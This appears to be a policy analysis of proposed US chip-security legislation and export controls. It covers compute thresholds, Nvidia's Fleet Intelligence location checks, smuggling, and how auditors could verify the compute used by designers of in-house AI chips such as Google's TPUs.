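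The second part is performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. It prevents a company from escaping the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Under the thresholds Commerce adopted in October 2023, the strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers some slower or less dense chips, such as those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Commerce can revise these numbers, so exporters have to check the version in force when they ship.

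The table applies the thresholds to five chips, using their makers' published peak speeds.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillions per second) | Bit length | TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | Yes |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 8 | 36,912 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 16 | 10,672 | Yes |
| Meta MTIA, first generation | 102 | 8 | About 820 | No |
| Meta MTIA, second generation | 354 | 8 | 2,832 | Yes, because of its density |

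The TPU v7 has more than seven times the rule's TPP threshold of 4,800, and Trainium2 has more than twice the threshold. Meta's second-generation chip has a TPP of only 2,832, but its silicon measures about 421 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 6.7. Even a modest in-house chip can therefore be subject to the same controls as an H100, although a formal classification might take account of details that this calculation leaves out.

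The threshold, a TPP of 4,800, is only about 30% of an H100's, so every accelerator that makes up a large part of the American stock exceeds it. Huawei's Ascend 910C, with about 77% of an H100's computing power, also exceeds it in principle, but an American law has little practical power over a Chinese company that sells Chinese-made chips.

A numerical threshold also gives companies a reason to design chips just below it. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, slightly under the second tier's threshold of 2,400, and its large silicon area keeps its performance density low. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway. The bill's reference to "substantially similar" items might let Commerce treat such a chip as covered without first rewriting the thresholds.

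The July 2025 draft let Commerce narrow the law to chips "marketed" for AI data centres. Meta doesn't market MTIA, its custom chip, to anyone, so it could have argued that the law didn't cover it. The June 2026 text removes that argument by referring to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres.

The exceptions are less likely to help the designers of accelerators. Ordinary central processors are exempt, as are network switches that mainly route traffic. The processor exemption doesn't extend to products similar to GPUs, and a TPU does much the same work as a GPU, so a company probably couldn't exempt a TPU by claiming that it is a processor but not a GPU. Because switches are exempt, the Act would be a poor basis for limiting how many chips a developer could connect.

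### A company's own data centres abroad

The duty applies when Google ships TPUs from the United States to its own data centre in Finland. The June text takes its definitions from the 2018 export law, which defines an export as the shipment of an item out of the country, so neither a sale nor a change of owner is required.

But Google would have an easy way to comply. Under the second accepted method, an American company can confirm that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce must first be satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, operates them itself, supervises their repair and handles their disposal. A hyperscaler with its own buildings and staff abroad could probably meet these conditions. Google already tracks its in-house chips, so it might need little more than an agreed report format.

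This method favours certain owners, whoever designed their chips. Microsoft could use it for Nvidia GPUs in its Irish data centre as well as for its own Maia chips. A TPU that Google sold to a foreign company would be harder to certify this way, because Google would no longer control it. The buyer's statement would count only if Commerce considered the buyer reliable. Otherwise the parties would have to arrange audits or a location check.

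Leasing raises a similar problem. If Broadcom or its financial partners owned TPUs that Anthropic used in a foreign data centre, the owner might have no staff there. The site's operator could more easily confirm where the chips were, but the lease would have to require it to.

A chip that never enters the United States is a harder case. TSMC makes many accelerators in Taiwan, and Google might have some of them built into racks in Asia and shipped straight to Finland. That would not be an ordinary American export, because the chips would not be leaving the United States. The bill also covers re-exports, or shipments from one foreign country to another, but only if American law already applies to the chips.

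Foreign direct product rules extend American export law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Some of these rules already apply to advanced chips bound for China, but they don't automatically cover every shipment between friendly countries. The July 2025 draft would have expressly allowed Commerce to issue such a rule for the covered chips, while the June 2026 text refers only to the department's existing powers. Unless Commerce used those powers, two identical TPUs in the same Finnish building could be subject to different legal requirements, depending on their shipping routes.

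The duty also covers in-country transfers, which the 2018 law defines as changes of end user or end use within one foreign country. It would therefore apply if Google sold TPUs in its Finnish data centre to another company, but not if Google rented out computing time on them, because the chips would stay where they are and Google would still operate them. Under the June text, Commerce would study ways to find out whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the duty itself covers only diversion.

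Other rules deal with remote use. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act has provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off clusters large enough to train advanced models. These rules mainly concern the companies that run the clusters, and they can work without chip designers adding anything to their chips.

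### Chips that stay in the United States

The June text doesn't direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. A TPU that Google installs in Iowa or an H100 that a neocloud installs in Texas would therefore need no security mechanism. If the neocloud later sold the H100 to a buyer abroad, the requirement would take effect at export.

The effect on coverage can be large. If designer *i* has a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of all capacity, and a fraction *e<sub>i</sub>* of its chips are subject to the export duty, the mandate covers the sum of *s<sub>i</sub>* × *e<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose that the duty applied to half of Nvidia's capacity and a fifth of Google's. With their shares of the stock at the end of 2025, it would cover

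0.665 × 0.5 + 0.184 × 0.2 = 0.37

or 37% of the total. A mandate on all of the two companies' chips would cover 85%. The fractions in this example are invented, and a rule on new exports would take years to cover even 37% of the stock. But the location of the chips can matter more than the number of designers that the law binds.

The domestic exemption does little harm if the purpose is to stop smuggling, since Commerce can check chips as they leave the country. It would matter much more to a regulator that wanted proof of how an American developer had trained a model, because the developer could do all its training in the United States on chips that need not produce any evidence.

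In practice, the Act might still affect some chips used in the United States. Nvidia sells the same models in many countries and would find it simpler to maintain one version of its firmware than two. An American owner might then have a GPU that could respond to a location challenge, but no law would require the owner to let it respond.

### The foundry rule's list of designers

The US government has already drawn up a list of trusted chip designers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a due-diligence rule for foundries, after processors made by TSMC were found in a Huawei accelerator. Huawei couldn't legally order such processors, so the department wanted foundries to check more carefully who was behind an order.

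Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process (roughly 16 nanometres or below) is a restricted AI chip. It needs a licence to ship the chip unless it can overcome that presumption. The simplest way is to show that the chip came from an approved or authorised designer, because the foundry may then rely on the designer's own account of the chip's performance. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must generally confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

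The original list named 33 approved designers. It included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent), as well as the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Many of the others, such as the aircraft maker Boeing, have little to do with large accelerators. OpenAI, which had no chip of its own yet, was not on the list.

Companies qualify as authorised designers by meeting conditions rather than by being named on a list. Until April 2026, the category covered companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, provided they had no parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. After that date, a designer had to apply for approval and could count as authorised for 180 days while the department considered its application.

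Commerce issued the foundry rule in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide chip controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the foundry rule in place. It is less clear whether Commerce has since changed the list or the arrangements for authorised designers.

The foundry rule binds the foundry and uses the designer's identity as evidence, whereas the Chip Security Act exempts the foundry and covers chips according to their performance. The list is some evidence that a regulator can keep track of several dozen designers when it only has to decide which ones to trust. Checking the firmware and keys of 33 companies would be far more work, but a mandate wouldn't need to include most of them, because the four largest American designers accounted for about 96% of the tracked stock at the end of 2025.

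The list could also give regulators early warning of new designers. A new designer has a strong reason to seek approval before it orders its first chips, because its foundry would otherwise have to treat them as restricted. A regulator could use the application to ask about the chip's expected performance and security features while the designer can still change them.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

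Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, has proposed a much stronger measure than the bill he now co-sponsors. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he was planning legislation that would direct Commerce to write rules for tracking exported chips and to require technology that stops a chip from starting up without the proper export licence. The Chip Security Act takes up tracking, but its clause on kill switches excludes the start-up block from what it directs Commerce to require.

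An operating licence would bind all the designers and operators of covered chips, as well as exporters. Under the June text, an exporter can often comply by sending auditors, and the designer may have nothing to do. A start-up check for the licence has to be in the chip's own firmware or hardware, so every designer whose chips needed a licence would have to build one. Operators would have to obtain and renew licences, and somebody would have to issue them.

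A basic version might need only firmware, on chips that already block unsigned code. But a data-centre chip can run for months without restarting, so the check would also have to repeat during use.

Foster's plan, as Reuters described it, concerned compliance with export controls. If Congress extended it to advanced chips inside the United States, Google would need permission to run its own TPUs in its own buildings, and the government would have to make sure Google hadn't signed firmware that skipped the check. In the example above, the mandate's coverage would rise from 37% to 85% once licensed chips had replaced the existing ones.

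## What does one dominant vendor make easier, and what does it make harder?

A government that relies on one dominant vendor can introduce a rule faster and supervise compliance more easily, but it depends on that vendor's cooperation, security and record-keeping. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where its GPUs are. No law required Nvidia to do this, and the first duties under the Chip Security Act would probably be a year away. But Nvidia had declined to endorse that bill, and its trade association had opposed it.

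### What is simpler with one vendor

If a government wants exported Nvidia chips to respond to location checks, its engineers can study one family of related designs. When they find a fault, one company can write, sign and release the correction. Operators still have to install the update, but it comes from a supplier whose firmware they already use.

A single vendor's sales records also help investigators. The United States is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, over suspected chip smuggling. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments about the case. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to it. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its list of companies it would not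 sell to. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

If Megaspeed had bought accelerators from four designers, Commerce would have needed records from all four, and each would have had to stop supplying the company. But even a dominant vendor soon loses track of its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

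Huang also described Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed. Chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. Location software could not have confirmed where the chips were while they were still boxed.

Contract terms are the fastest tool a vendor has. Nvidia may have no direct contract with the company that operates its chips, but it can require its customers to pass a condition on to that operator, or refuse further supply if the operator ignores it. The threat of losing supply is strongest when the operator has few other suppliers.

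A vendor can also apply a national rule more widely than the law requires. The Commerce Department's remote-access rules of November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to implement the rules worldwide. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, a less authoritative source, says Nvidia had already capped the share of GPUs that cloud companies could rent out for developing Chinese AI.

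### How Fleet Intelligence works

The software in Nvidia's announcement is called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional monitoring service and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. NVIDIA's technical description presents it mainly as a way to keep large groups of GPUs running well. It works as follows:

1. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on the server containing the GPUs. The agent can read data but can't change the server's settings.
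2. The agent collects data on power, temperature, use, errors and network connections, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia.
3. On newer GPUs, it also collects measurements of the firmware and settings, which the GPU signs with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust.
4. A second Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or on demand.
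5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download them as a report.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool locates a GPU using data from the server and the delay in its communications. The signed measurements don't show location. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location during audits, or when the requirement will start, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

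An operator could fake an internet address or unsigned data from the server much more easily than a timed reply signed by the GPU itself.

The tool's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but doesn't collect signed measurements from them. The limitation seems to be in the tool, since the H100 supports attestation. Hopper chips were more than half of the 7 million GPUs that, by Huang's count, Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

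### Who can audit it, and who is exempt

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses those records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has released the code for Fleet Intelligence's agent as open source, so anyone can check what the agent sends to Nvidia. An auditor would still have to test whether Nvidia's service interprets the data correctly.

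The requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, though perhaps not all of them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it covers "some" AI-specific data centres abroad, and Reuters' report in The Standard says it covers "certain" cloud companies. American neoclouds operating at home are exempt. Hyperscalers, and the universities, governments and ordinary companies that own GPUs abroad, are probably exempt too because they aren't neoclouds. It is unclear how Nvidia will treat an American neocloud's data centre in Malaysia.

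These exemptions leave out a common smuggling route. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports GPUs legally and re-exports them to China under new labels. A company that never runs the chips has no reason to install the agent. The requirement should work better against a real cloud company that moves some of its chips after installing them, because those chips would stop reporting or appear in the wrong place.

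Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and the true share is lower because it has shipped many more since. Fleet Intelligence also covers fewer GPUs than the "hundreds of thousands" in Nvidia's own cloud service. The figure comes from before the requirement took effect, so it should rise, but Nvidia has not published how many GPUs the affected neoclouds own. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of GPUs covered does not measure how well the tool prevents diversion.

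TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for neoclouds that refuse. Nvidia could cut off their supply, but it would be turning away customers. It could also narrow or drop the requirement once Congress lost interest, whereas a law would be harder to abandon, though slower to take effect.

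### When the vendor resists

A company has a strong bargaining position when a government depends on its cooperation alone. Nvidia also has more to lose from export rules than its rivals. When the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in April 2025, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion and AMD about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

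Nvidia showed its influence over the GAIN AI Act, which would have regulated chip sales rather than chip features. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed 77 to 20 in autumn 2025. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, chip companies would have had to fill outstanding American orders before selling abroad, and could not have offered foreign buyers better prices.

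The final defence bill left the measure out. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it, with the White House's support. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met Donald Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025, while technology companies were lobbying heavily on AI policy. A year later Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the measure, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang said he didn't know the bill's details and didn't recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, although he had told reporters it was. Because the White House also wanted the measure removed, it is hard to tell how much Nvidia influenced the outcome.

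The dispute over tracking was partly about technical feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" requirements. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

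Nvidia had disputed the need for tracking in response to an earlier inquiry from MIT Technology Review. According to Infobae, Nvidia said in its October statement that the authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, tiny compared with the capacity China already had. In December, Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

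Foster's account and the association's claim could both be true. The association represents many chip companies, and a requirement that Nvidia could meet with a software update might be much harder for another member. A method can also work on one chip in a demonstration and still fail too often across millions. A regulator can't tell from the association's statement which members would have trouble, or with what.

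The trade groups had asked for location verification to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it became compulsory. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, rejects the argument that more testing is needed first, and quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop". Nobody can test the technology at global scale without deploying it, but a government could start with a few thousand chips and publish the error rate before extending the requirement to the rest.

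Nvidia's political position weakened in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Foster said the scandal had increased support for tracking among his colleagues. Nvidia announced its new requirement the day before House members questioned Huang in private. The Standard called the announcement "a notable shift" for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

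When one vendor dominates, whether a rule passes can depend heavily on that company's standing in Washington. Nvidia, with the White House's support, helped defeat a measure in 2025, and Congress moved towards stricter ones in 2026 after a scandal that had little to do with whether tracking works.

Several designers might be less united in resisting regulation. The GAIN AI Act would have restricted Nvidia's exports but given American buyers priority, and some of the largest of those buyers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, design their own chips. But the designers' interests are closer on tracking. Each would have to do extra engineering and might lose foreign customers, so having more designers would not necessarily mean less resistance.

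### One flaw, one key

Fleet Intelligence relies on Nvidia's root of trust and on services Nvidia runs. An attacker who stole a key that Nvidia uses to vouch for its GPUs might be able to create false identities for a great many GPUs. A stolen firmware-signing key could let the attacker load software that reported false information. The damage would depend on how many products shared the key, and might be limited to one generation of chips.

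Binding more designers spreads this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose that each designer has the same probability *p* of a serious security failure in a given year, that the failures are independent, and that each one affects all of that designer's chips. If designer *i* has a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the capacity under the mandate, the expected share affected is

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* × *p* = *p*

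because the shares add up to one. The average loss is therefore the same for one designer as for four. But the probability of at least one failure among *n* designers is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 10%, this rises from 10% with one designer to about 34% with four.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mandate's purpose. A smuggler needs only one kind of chip with a broken location check, so four separate systems give smugglers more chances than one would. A regulator that wants proof of how developers trained their models may prefer four systems, because a single failure would leave at least some of the evidence intact.

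At present, however, having four designers protects against a security flaw much less than it would if their shares were equal. Nvidia designed about 69% of the combined capacity of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon at the end of 2025 (66.5 / 96.5). A flaw shared by all of Nvidia's chips would undermine most of the mandate even if the other three designers' chips were perfectly secure.

Nvidia's own compliance record is a separate concern, because a vendor that runs the checking service could overlook problems among its customers. After Nvidia's general counsel testified, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company probably had "controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). At the Senate hearing, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether such companies could hold sensitive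 technology "without perpetual oversight" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

A government could depend less on Nvidia by running the landmark servers itself and keeping its own copy of the chip register. Nvidia would still have to supply the keys and firmware, but it would no longer judge whether a chip had given the right answer.

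### Distrust abroad

Foreign suspicion of chip tracking falls mainly on the dominant vendor. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip. Transformer reported that American proposals to track chips appeared to have fuelled their concerns.

Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers could exploit such features and that a secret back door was always a dangerous vulnerability, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This is a good argument against a hidden way to control a chip or read its data, but a weak one against a timed location check, which needs neither a kill switch nor a back door and can use a published method.

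But buyers who don't trust the American government may not accept the distinction. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia, when it previewed Fleet Intelligence, stressed that the service was optional and contained no hardware tracking. A year later, Nvidia was requiring foreign companies to use the same service to prove where their GPUs were. The requirement is compatible with the earlier description because the agent is software, not a tracking device in the chip, but a foreign customer could reasonably wonder what Nvidia might require next.

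If the same rule applied to AMD and Google, Nvidia would no longer be the only target of such complaints. The suspicion would remain, because all three are American companies under the same government. Publishing the code and limiting what the agent may collect would do more to answer the complaints, and neither step depends on the number of designers.

### Have rivals shown that tracking works?

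Regulators often know less about a product than the company that makes it. A company's claim that a feature is impossible is much less convincing if another designer already offers it. This has happened only to a limited extent with chip tracking.

The best example is Google, which tracks its own TPUs to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Google hasn't had to convince an outside auditor or track chips in the hands of an uncooperative owner. It is less clear what AMD or Amazon could demonstrate.

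Most of the evidence that tracking is feasible comes from Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that much of the technology was already built into them, and independent experts agreed. The demonstration of a location check on the H100 used ordinary rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Because Nvidia's chips are widely available, outsiders could run the tests that a competitor might otherwise have run. This weakens the case for extending a mandate to more designers in order to learn what is feasible.

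The stronger reason to bind other designers is coverage. A mandate on Nvidia alone would cover about two-thirds of the tracked stock, while one on the four largest American designers would cover about 96%. That gain would justify three more sets of audits if the mandate needed wide coverage to achieve its purpose. A government concerned only with smuggling could reasonably start with Nvidia, where the software already exists, and give the others a later deadline.

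Rivals have had little reason to demonstrate a tracking feature, because few customers want to pay for one and showing that it works would make a mandate more likely. Export licences could change that. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new remote-access rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. If Commerce approved shipments faster for chips with a reliable location check, AMD and Google would risk losing sales to Nvidia unless they built one too.

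## Does it matter that many custom chips stay with the company that designed them?

A mandate meant only to stop smuggling can leave out custom chips that stay in their designer's own data centres with little loss, but one meant to prove what an AI developer did must cover them, because the developer may have designed the chips itself. The case for an exemption is also weakening, because Google began delivering TPUs to customers' buildings in 2026 and Amazon plans to start delivering Trainium systems in late 2027.

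### In-house, rented and delivered chips

Some chips that stay with their designer do the designer's own work, such as a TPU that runs Gemini in a Google building. The designer rents out others to customers, who send their work over a network. A delivered chip, by contrast, goes to a building that another company controls.

Custody of a chip, meaning physical access to it, changes only on delivery. A leasing company can own thousands of chips without ever having custody of them, and custody matters more than ownership for smuggling.

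Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Most of Google's capacity was in TPUs, while the other four got most of theirs from Nvidia.

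### Why in-house chips are hard to smuggle

Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company or distributor. When Google keeps a TPU in-house, there is no customer who could resell it, and Google already tracks where it is. Some risk remains from dishonest staff, theft in transit and careless disposal of old hardware.

A stolen TPU would also be hard to use. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, describes a TPU system as a combination of hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A thief with a few loose chips would lack the rest of the system, whereas stolen Nvidia GPUs would fit servers that many companies make.

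That protection is weakening as Google and Amazon make their chips easier to use. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* described new versions of two popular programs for running AI models. The new versions let models written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, run on TPUs mostly without rewriting. Amazon has a similar tool for Trainium. This software would help an unauthorised buyer as much as the legitimate customers it attracts.

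The smuggling figures that Epoch AI cites are all for Nvidia chips. Erich Grunewald and a co-author estimated, with significant uncertainty, that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. Reports from 2025 describe further shipments worth several billion dollars. The absence of TPUs and Trainium chips from these figures fits the view that in-house chips are hard to smuggle, but it is weak evidence, because someone investigating Nvidia shipments would be unlikely to notice a missing TPU.

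The argument for leaving out in-house chips also applies to many Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers owned 71% of the tracked stock. TPUs and Trainium chips made up about 24% of the stock, so about 47% consisted of chips that hyperscalers owned but hadn't designed. An Nvidia GPU running in a guarded Microsoft building is about as hard to steal as a TPU in a Google building. If secure custody justifies an exemption, the exemption should depend on who holds the chip, regardless of who designed it. The Chip Security Act would accept statements from a chip's owner, which already work roughly this way.

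### When a company verifies itself

Google shows most clearly why the exemption fails when the purpose is proof. TPUs provided about 3.8 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly three quarters. Epoch AI's range for TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million, which would put their share between 72% and 79% if Google's other chips amounted to about 1.2 million.

If a regulator required meters only in Nvidia chips, Google could do a large training run unrecorded on a small part of its TPU fleet. Less than 3% of Google's TPU capacity is equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, these would perform about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order, in about two weeks.

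Extending the mandate to Google would put meters in its TPUs, but Google would design the meter, run the data center and train the model. It would probably also sign the meter's firmware. Google could therefore falsify a count without involving any other company. OpenAI, by contrast, rented most of its compute at the end of 2025 from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. To falsify a count on a rented Nvidia GPU, it would have to break the chip's security or get Nvidia's help, and the cloud company's bills would still show how many chips OpenAI had used.

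That is no evidence that Google would cheat, but a rival developer or a foreign government would have little reason to take its word. Nvidia isn't fully separate from its customers either. It has invested in CoreWeave and at least six other neoclouds, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*.

Even a total for all of Google's chips would not be enough, because Google could hide part of a training run by recording it as another kind of work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running Gemini for companies. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, probably uses slightly less than half, including the compute that runs its models for users. Google also uses AI chips for recommendations and other products.

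### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who wanted to confirm Google's account of a training run would need several things from outside the company, or under outside control:

1. **A complete list of chips.** Broadcom and MediaTek know how many TPUs they have supplied, and TSMC knows how many wafers it has made. The auditor could compare their records with Google's register and then visit data centres to check a random sample.
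2. **Genuine keys.** If Google alone creates the chips' keys, it could register chips that don't exist or give one chip's identity to another. The auditor could watch the keys being created at the factory, or have a laboratory examine chips taken from the racks.
3. **Known firmware.** The auditor would read the source code, build the firmware independently and compare it with what each chip reports having loaded. Future chips could also require a second signature from an outside body, so that Google couldn't change the firmware alone.
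4. **A link between the count and the model.** A meter counts operations but can't tell whether they trained a new model or answered users' questions. The auditor could choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat it from Google's saved data and see whether the results match.

The last check would expose Google's most valuable secrets, so it would probably have to happen inside Google's buildings on machines both sides trusted. The auditor would also need the right to arrive unannounced.

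Electricity use would be a useful but coarse check on the list of chips. According to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, a million TPUs amount to more than a gigawatt of capacity, or more than one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, 10,000 hidden TPUs would draw about 10 megawatts. That is only 2% of a 500-megawatt site's capacity, which an auditor could easily mistake for normal variation.

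The auditor would have to do much of this work for any developer. But when another company uses Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia could supply the shipping records and vouch for the chips' keys and firmware. For TPUs, the auditor would have to obtain or check each of these independently of Google.

The Indian Express' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges* reports that the TPU 8tx, Google's planned chip for confidential computing, encrypts data in hardware, which protects the customer's secrets. An auditor of Google would face a different problem, because it would need protection against the company that designed the encryption.

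### What renting changes

When a developer rents custom chips, the company that designed them keeps the chips, but the developer runs its own work on them. Anthropic runs more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026). Amazon had announced a total of 1.4 million in early 2026, so one outside customer may be using most of them.

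A regulator could ask Amazon or Google how many chips a customer had rented and for how long, without needing any new feature in the chip. Those records set an upper limit on the customer's computation:

*C*<sub>max</sub> = *n* × *o* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *o* is each chip's peak speed and *t* is the rental time. A TPU v7 can perform about 4.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so 600,000 of them could perform at most 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 30 days.

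That is the most computation the customer could have done on those chips, and it is 70 times the old reporting threshold. The customer could have done many large training runs, or none if it used the chips only to answer users' questions. A rental record is therefore good evidence of how much computing power a developer had, but not of how the developer used it.

Google and Amazon can report on Anthropic's work more independently than on their own, but they have a commercial interest in keeping a large customer happy. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing the cloud company's bills with the developer's accounts.

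### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres. In July 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company had "delivered to customer data centers for the first time in Q2". *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that she did not name the customers. Google still kept most TPUs to use itself or rent out. Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* reports that its TPU sales were worth billions of dollars by October and that Google expected them to rise sharply in 2027.

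Anthropic, the largest known outside customer for Google's TPUs, announced plans in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. ServerNews, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic would rent about 600,000 TPU v7 chips through Google Cloud and buy about 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which previously focused on cryptocurrency mining, would provide the buildings for the purchased chips. Fluidstack, a neocloud, would install and test the equipment and look after it remotely.

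TeraWulf or Cipher could count the racks, Fluidstack could see which chips were working, and Anthropic would know what it had run on them. Google could check the chips' signatures if it held the keys and Anthropic let the chips connect. These companies are not fully independent of one another, because Google owns part of TeraWulf and has given financial guarantees for Fluidstack's agreements with both site owners.

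Anthropic's second, much larger agreement provides about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, and ITPro reports that the "vast majority" will be in the United States. At one kilowatt or more per chip, that is at most 3.5 million chips. If each were as powerful as a TPU v7, they would equal about 8 million H100s, roughly twice Google's TPU capacity at the end of 2025. It is unclear who will own these chips or whose buildings they will be in. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom suggest Google won't own all of them, but a leased chip could still be in a Google data centre.

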